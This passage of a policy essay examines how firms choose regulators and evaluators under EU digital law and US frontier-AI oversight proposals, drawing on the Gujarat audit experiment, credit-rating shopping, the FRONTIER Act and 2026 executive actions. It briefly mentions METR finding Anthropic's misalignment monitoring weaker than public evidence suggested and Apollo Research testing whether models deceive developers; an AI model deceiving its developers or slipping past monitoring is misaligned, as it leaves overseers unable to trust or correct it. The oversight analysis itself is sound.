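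Cases could also be slow because the regulator is weak rather than friendly. Irish taxpayers fund the DPC, so it does not depend on fees from Google the way the Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from Washington Mutual. But a few American multinationals pay a large share of Ireland's corporation tax, which gives the government a reason to keep them happy. Critics objected in 2025 when the government appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had worked in public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, as one of the three data protection commissioners. She and her colleagues later fined Google €403 million, which is some evidence against capture, though Google was not her former employer.

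### The largest platforms answer to Brussels

Lawmakers had seen the GDPR's problems when they wrote the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on illegal content and other online risks. The DSA makes the Commission the main supervisor of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Only the Commission enforces their special duties, such as assessing the risks their services pose to society, and it can take over other cases from national regulators. A platform of this size that moved its headquarters from Dublin to Luxembourg would therefore still be supervised by the Commission for those duties and still pay the Commission's fees.

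Smaller platforms still answer mainly to the country where they are established. A foreign company with no EU establishment answers to the country where it appoints a legal representative. The messaging service Telegram chose a representative in Belgium and reported about 41 million EU users in early 2024, just under the threshold. Its count may have been accurate, but any company near the threshold has an incentive to keep its count low.

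### How the AI Act divided authority

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, distinguishes general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, from AI systems, which are products that may be built on such models. The Commission has exclusive authority over the models, which it exercises through its AI Office. The Act left most systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to national authorities.

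The EU regulates AI systems much like toys or machines, so authorities in any country where a system is sold can investigate it. A company cannot use the location of its headquarters to choose one lead authority for the whole EU, as it can under the GDPR.

The Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models on August 2, 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

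### What the Digital Omnibus changes

In November 2025 the Commission proposed two laws, known as the Digital Omnibus, to simplify EU technology rules. One amends the AI Act, and the other would amend the GDPR and several other laws. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission estimated that the changes would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, while critics saw them as deregulation.

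The AI part took effect on July 27, 2026, after Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It delays the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. It also moves oversight of more systems from national authorities to the AI Office.

Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same corporate group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest platforms and search engines. However, national authorities still supervise several kinds of systems built on a group's own model, including those used in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and some that police, border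 agencies and financial institutions provide.

A developer might train a model in one subsidiary and sell a hiring tool built on it through another. The AI Office would supervise that tool because the new text treats the group as one. Otherwise, the developer could avoid the AI Office by splitting its business in two. But if an unrelated company builds the same tool on the same model, national authorities supervise the tool. A developer could therefore still move the tool to national supervision by leaving the final product to a partner, though it would give up some control and profit. In either case, national authorities supervise the employers that use the tool.

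The law also limits cooperation between the Commission's own departments. Officials need a company's consent to use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the DSA, or the reverse. A platform could therefore refuse to let the Commission use evidence about its chatbot in a second investigation.

The GDPR part has moved more slowly. On October 21, 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position. It rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Ireland led the drafting because it held the Council's rotating presidency. In *KI*, the group noyb cited a leaked paper and accused Ireland of putting AI companies' profits before fundamental rights. A presidency can shape a text but needs other governments' votes, and on this definition the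 Council was stricter than the Commission. In Parliament, a split within the largest party group had paused negotiations by early December, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv.

One of the Commission's proposals could send more cases to Ireland. Rules on cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, come from a separate law without a one-stop-shop, which let France fine Google €325 million in September 2025, partly over cookies, without waiting for Ireland. The Commission wants to move the cookie rules into the GDPR wherever personal data is involved. The Irish authority, which already leads on Google's GDPR cases, would then probably handle these cookie cases too, unless lawmakers add an exception.

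### Where companies can still choose a country

| Law | Supervisor of the largest companies | Choice that remains |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Authority of the main establishment | Where to put the office that makes decisions about data |
| DSA | Mainly the Commission | Home country or legal representative, for smaller platforms |
| AI Act, models | AI Office | Almost none |
| AI Act, systems | AI Office or national authorities | Which country's testing programme to join |

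Regulatory sandboxes are testing programmes that let companies develop AI systems under an authority's guidance. A company that follows the guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the AI Act, so a lenient sandbox could be valuable. Member states have until August 2027 to set up sandboxes, and the AI Office can run one for systems it supervises. Some companies will also be able to choose a private assessor from another member state.

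### The risks of a central office

Central supervision prevents companies from playing countries against one another, but it gives lobbyists a single target. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, estimated in 2025 that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions. The Commission is also more exposed to foreign pressure than a privacy regulator because it negotiates trade for the whole EU. It has to deal with American tariff threats and also decides whether to fine American companies.

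The United States has openly pressured the European Union over its digital rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the US government barred five people from entering the country: Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, and four members of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

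The evidence that pressure has changed decisions is mixed. In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner reportedly delayed a competition fine against Google because of trade talks with Washington. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine days later. The short delay did little harm, but outsiders would find it harder to detect an investigation that officials never opened or a fine they quietly reduced.

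The GDPR has a safeguard against this that the AI Act lacks. If Ireland proposes a weak penalty, other national authorities can force a vote and overrule it. Under the AI Act, a national authority that suspects a violation by a company the AI Office supervises can ask the office to act. The office must reply within four months, but it may refuse if it gives reasons, and the national authorities cannot vote to overrule it.

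## How firms choose their private evaluators

When a law relies on private assessors, as the EU's AI Act does for some products, choosing an assessor is a limited form of choosing a regulator. The firm remains under the same statute and agency, but it selects and pays its assessor and can hire a different one next time. An assessor who wants repeat business has the same reason to be lenient as a bank supervisor funded by fees from the banks it oversees, and a firm can change assessors much more easily than a bank can change its charter.

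A firm can gain from choosing among assessors even if all of them are honest. Suppose three assessors independently score a product's safety out of 100, and their errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. A firm that commissions all three and publishes only the highest score will overstate the product's safety by about 8.5 points on average. If the product is harder to assess and the standard deviation is 20 points, the overstatement doubles to about 17. If the firm has to accept one assessor picked at random, the score is right on average.

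### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when firms lose this choice comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified private auditor, based on three visits. The plants chose and paid the auditors, though the rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost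 around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
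- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

To find out how accurate ordinary audits were, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

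Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the back-checks found only 14% there.

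About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

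Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the pay mattered, but the change applied to every plant in the new system at once, so there was no randomised comparison. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without checks on the readings, a plant could pay an assigned auditor on the side. And if plants still chose their auditors, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks.

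They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. For AI, the most important difference is probably measurement. A back-checker in Gujarat could sample the same chimney with the same kind of instrument as the original auditor, while two teams testing an AI model may not agree on which dangers to test for.

### Credit-rating shopping

Credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower will not repay, also depend on the companies they judge. Before the 2008 crisis, a bank selling mortgage securities could ask several agencies for preliminary ratings, then hire the agency that gave the most favourable one. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled this practice with honest agencies. In their model, the agencies disagreed more about complicated securities, so shopping inflated the published ratings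 of those securities more, as in the example of the three assessors.

The agencies may have been biased as well. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have stopped issuers of securities built from pools of loans from choosing which agency rated them first. A board under the SEC would have assigned the agency. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the idea, then create an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. SEC staff published the study in December 2012 and the commission held a public discussion the following year, but it did not adopt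 a system.

Rating agencies and other critics told the SEC that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as one the government endorsed. The board would also have needed a way to judge accuracy, which is difficult when the default that reveals a bad rating may be years away. The SEC chose milder rules, adopted in 2014, that required more disclosure and kept sales staff away from rating decisions. Since the statute left the decision to the SEC, opponents of assignment only had to persuade the agency not to adopt it.

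The Gujarat results partly address the first objection, because paying assigned auditors for accuracy gave them a reason to do good work. But the researchers could measure that accuracy within weeks. A board that assigned bond raters would have had to wait much longer to judge their accuracy, or rely on a second opinion.

### Regulatory markets for AI

Some proposals would give private evaluators of AI more authority than auditors or rating agencies have. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, and the regulators would compete to find the best ways to achieve them. Hadfield and Clark argued that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, and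 that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers certified by an authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. If the government revoked the body's licence for negligence, those developers would lose that protection until they joined another body. This would give them some reason to avoid a careless certifier, though not much if they expected the government to revoke licences rarely.

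Both proposals let the developer choose its evaluator and rely on the government to punish leniency. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, examines how such punishment might work, using a model in which companies and private regulators adapt to one another. Rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour worked badly, because companies learned how hard their regulators looked and adjusted. The paper recommends paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The government would then need enough expertise of its own to find what the regulators had missed.

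### Two kinds of examiner in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require two kinds of private examiner, a compliance auditor and an independent verification organization (IVO). The government would license IVOs to assess developers' safety practices. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, praised the bill for licensing competing verifiers and letting them improve their methods instead of fixing one way of testing in law.

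| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Main question | Does the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the developer's precautions good enough? |
| Licence | None | From the Commerce Department |
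| Who chooses | The developer | The developer |
| Pay | Cannot depend on the audit's results | No specific rule, but regulations must cover conflicts of interest and funding |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time |

A developer would have to give an IVO access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. The developer could impose narrow security rules, but the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model.

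The bill is weaker on how IVOs are chosen and paid. Nothing in it stops a developer from replacing an IVO it finds too strict. The bill bars developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to its findings but has no such rule for IVOs, even though they have far more discretion. An IVO must judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. State and federal bank examiners also differed most on matters of judgment, so developers could gain a good deal from finding an IVO whose judgment they liked.

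The government could address these problems in the licensing regulations. A licence alone might not be enough, because the auditors in Gujarat had licences too. Much would depend on whether the Commerce Department checked the IVOs' work. The bill lets the department order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, similar to a back-check. But an IVO would have no fixed chance of being rechecked, whereas the auditors in Gujarat knew that the researchers would recheck a fifth of their readings.

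The bill's penalty for leniency resembles the one in *Both Eyes Open*. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A lenient IVO would mainly risk losing its licence, because the bill largely protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This immunity could persuade capable organisations to take on work they might otherwise be unable to insure, but it also removes the private lawsuits that would give IVOs a reason to be careful even under a passive regulator.

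### Assigned evaluators and unlicensed ones

Trahan later proposed a revised FRONTIER Act under which the government would assign evaluators to developers instead of letting developers choose them. She released a summary on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

This is closer to the first change in the Gujarat experiment, although the government need not assign evaluators at random. If an official picked each evaluator, developers could lobby that official for a lenient one. A lottery among qualified evaluators would leave them less to lobby for. Duflo and colleagues thought random assignment would not be enough unless the fee covered the cost of a proper audit, since an underpaid evaluator can still save money by testing less.

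Anthropic's own draft bill would loosen the rules instead. On October 16 Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that evaluators would not need a licence under the bill. There is a reasonable case for this, because licensing takes time and could exclude small research groups that do some of the best testing. But the government would lose its simplest way to remove an evaluator that was too lenient, and any developer free to pick its own evaluator would have more to choose from.

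The draft shows which rules Anthropic was prepared to support, but it is not evidence that the company wanted to avoid scrutiny. The day before Politico published the bill, Anthropic had announced that it was letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

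| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Who publishes | METR | Each assessor |
| What the company can remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Other control over publication | No veto | Can request a delay |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

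These arrangements can produce criticism. On October 20 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and readers had to take METR's word for this. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would receive an IVO's full report and could rule on disputed redactions to the public version, a power that a private agreement cannot give the department.

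The comparison with bank examiners is also incomplete, because they work for a public agency and a bank cannot dismiss them for writing an unwelcome report. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and admitted them voluntarily. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs access to its models and staff, which it could lose if the relationship ends. METR's review is evidence that this has not kept METR quiet, but it is a single case from a period when both companies wanted to show that they welcomed scrutiny.

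### Too few evaluators to choose from

A common objection to random assignment is that very few organisations can assess a frontier model. In Gujarat, by contrast, 42 audit firms were working in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it needed. OpenAI lists four assessors, and one of them, METR, also works inside Anthropic. A rule against assessing two competitors at once would shrink the pool further. Evaluators also specialise, so a lottery could give a developer one poorly suited to its greatest risk. Apollo Research, for example, is known for testing whether models deceive their developers, while Goodfire studies models' internal workings.

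The shortage makes assignment harder to run, but it also makes it more dangerous to let developers choose. If three IVOs divided five developers equally, each developer would provide 60% of an IVO's income from this work, at least four times the share that Washington Mutual provided of its supervisor's budget. Assignment would help even with only two IVOs, mainly because a developer could not dismiss the one it was given. The problem of specialities is also manageable, since the July bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment, so the government could assign the lead organisation and let it hire the specialists.

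A shortage of IVOs does more to weaken the threat of revocation. If only two or three exist, closing one could leave developers without an assessor, so officials will hesitate to do it. American prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005, when they let the accounting firm KPMG avoid a criminal trial over illegal tax shelters. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another large auditor so soon after Arthur Andersen collapsed.

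The July bill would not require assessments until a year after the government licensed the first IVO with room for a client, so a slow start to the market would delay the requirement. Congress's audit office would report every year on how many IVOs existed and how independent they were. More organisations might enter the market if the government guaranteed them a share of the work at a fair fee. In Gujarat, each audit firm received plants to audit in proportion to its number of certified teams, which gave small firms work without overloading them.

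The government could also do the assessments itself, which would leave developers no evaluator to choose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that private assessment capacity would have to be built from scratch, and that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent. But the government would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, often competing with the companies it was assessing, and a new administration could cut the unit's budget or tell it to be lenient.

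## Who oversees frontier AI in the United States

No federal statute makes any agency responsible for supervising frontier AI. As of December 2026, several bodies divide the work, relying on presidential orders and on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. A small unit of the Commerce Department tests frontier models, but it cannot require developers to hand over a model, and it cannot block a release.

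| Body | Legal basis | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's testing unit (CAISSI) | Voluntary agreements | Tests the models that developers submit |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Can require a licence for exports |
| White House cyber and science offices | Statutes that make them advisers and coordinators | None directly |
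| National Security Agency (NSA) | Executive order of June 2026 | Decides which models meet a secret threshold |
| Director of National Intelligence | The president's choice to lead a task force | None directly |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 | Can investigate and sue over unfair or deceptive practices |
| States | Their own statutes | Can require disclosures and punish violations |

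The FTC's authority is the oldest and one of the broadest. A developer that lied to customers about its safety precautions would probably violate the FTC Act of 1914, which has a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and the commission can demand documents and testimony. But it has no power to review a model before release, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban.

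Only states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the regulator that sued to stop the national fintech charter. Florida has gone further, seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

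### The testing unit in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and took its current name in 2025. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since.

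Two White House officials began helping to run CAISI around the time of the April firing, at the invitation of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. They were Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, dated the invitation to about April. Congress gave neither man's office power to regulate companies, so helping to run CAISI gave them influence over model testing that their own statutes did not.

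According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that was nearly identical to one he had abruptly postponed in May. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that joins the framework can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose.

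The order never mentions CAISI and gives the commerce secretary only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The classified test also covers only hacking, so the NSA would have no reason to designate a model whose main danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the secret standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. It also noted that the order gives no criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner.

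A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials believed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the report.

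On August 3 the White House announced that the voluntary AI testing framework was final. It did not release the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). That month, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's public reports had stopped.

On September 29, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era of "super intelligence". By mid-October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Leading AI executives also signed a voluntary safety accord with the president on September 29. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would check their compliance.

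Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, leads it. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that the group would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

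Eight days later, Reuters reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials said the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

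Critics fear the White House will soften or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters of the change think a unit closer to the president will get more attention and perhaps more money. The unit was never legally independent, since its director reported to the commerce secretary, whom the president could always instruct. Jason Marisam's account of how presidents choose among agencies fits this case well, because Trump changed who leads on frontier AI without asking Congress. The instruction to stop publishing probably matters more than the change of supervisors. While CAISI published its evaluations, outsiders could compare them with what the government did, whoever was in charge.

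Some public work continues. In late October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the chemistry risks that models pose, which it developed with the unit, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other researchers can use the test to measure models, but it does not replace the government's findings about particular models.

The Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). No federal statute requires this, so the deadline depends on developers' cooperation or on what else the administration could do to a company that refused.

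### Export law and Anthropic's models

The June order ruled out a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute to support it, and the order invoked none. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to require a single company to obtain a licence.

On June 12 Lutnick signed a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement applied worldwide, and it covered many foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably tell American users from foreign ones at that scale, so it switched both models off for everyone.

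The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company privately that it needs a licence. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department relied on two provisions. One is a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the letter restricted foreigners of every nationality. The other is a section of the 2018 export law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

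Even if the models count as controlled technology, the department must show that using one is an export. Its rules treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But Fable's users send prompts and receive answers without seeing the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The bureau had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

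The department's best reply is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. If enough answers can transfer the model's abilities, access does give away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's essay draws a close comparison with ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Distillation therefore seems a weak reason to treat access to a model differently.

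Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on June 23, but a court may never settle the question. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that by June 27 the department had let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the department ended the controls on June 30. If a later case does reach a ruling, *Loper Bright* means judges will not have to accept the bureau's reading of "release". However, Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review, so a challenger would have fewer arguments than in an ordinary case against an agency.

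Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, answered questions about the letter at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said it had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. When asked whether his bureau had analysed the risk, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, the testing unit elsewhere in the department. On this account, the bureau holds the legal power but relies on CAISI to assess the risk. The bureau spends $122 million a year on enforcement alone, about twelve times CAISI's whole budget, though that money covers enforcement for all kinds of exports.

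Kessler would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards before the letter went out. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations by then, so outsiders could not check his account. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

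The episode also made the voluntary June framework harder for developers to refuse. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concluded that the framework is voluntary in name only. That fairly describes the pressure on developers, but a licensing law would also specify what they had to prove and how they could appeal.

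Export law is also a poor substitute for such a statute because it can leave Americans free to use an unsafe model, which can do as much damage as it would with foreign users. The June letter removed the models from the whole market only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that checked every customer's passport could have kept serving Americans, and its American staff could have kept using the models internally.

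### Where Congress might put authority

Six proposals would give a federal body a clearer legal basis, and all of them would put it in the Commerce Department. Dashes mark unconfirmed details.

| Proposal | Host | Head | Appointed by | Funding | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Commerce (CAISI) | Director | Commerce secretary | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | None of its own, but attorneys general can seek injunctions |
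| House Science Committee bill | NIST, in Commerce | Director | Commerce secretary, through an under secretary | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Commerce | Under secretary for AI security | Commerce secretary | No amount authorised, limited fees | The secretary can suspend or restrict a model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Commerce | — | — | — | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Commerce | — | — | — | Yes |
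| MONITOR Act | Commerce | — | — | — | Yes, through approval before release |

The Great American AI Act draft would have turned CAISI into a regulator with ten times its current budget. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, CAISI could pay technical experts more than the normal federal pay scale allows and would license private evaluators. Developers that broke the transparency rules would face fines of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could also enforce those rules in court.

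The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, but as introduced it left out CAISI. It would give nearly all the regulatory work to a new under secretary, whose post it creates in a single line of its definitions. This official would have 180 days to write the main regulations, with no authorised budget and no special hiring powers. Unlike other under secretaries of commerce, this one would not need a presidential nomination or a Senate vote, so senators would have no chance to question a candidate about ties to the industry. The secretary would hold the emergency power to suspend a model and would only have to consult the under secretary.

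The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would write the testing centre into law, but it would deny the director any regulatory or enforcement authority and close the centre after five years. The director could take part in White House discussions of AI policy and send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The centre could choose whether to publish its evaluations, and it would need a developer's consent to disclose information the developer had shared. No federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. The committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

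The later bills are stronger. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as putting the administration's current approach into law. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards but would let the government block a dangerous model.

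Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on developers. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing itself, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). Without a new law, the administration would have to find an existing statute that could make such standards binding, as it tried to do with export controls.

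Commerce is a convenient choice because it already houses the testing unit and the export bureau. But its founding statute also gives it a duty to foster and develop American commerce. A secretary who could appoint and fire the regulator and decide whether to suspend a model would have to weigh safety against that duty every time. Most of these arrangements also leave the final decision to the president, who can fire the secretary at will.

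None of the proposals is law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Like the CLARITY Act, any that have not passed by January will have to start again, under the Democratic majority that Dille (2026) described in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

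### Which committee would oversee the overseer

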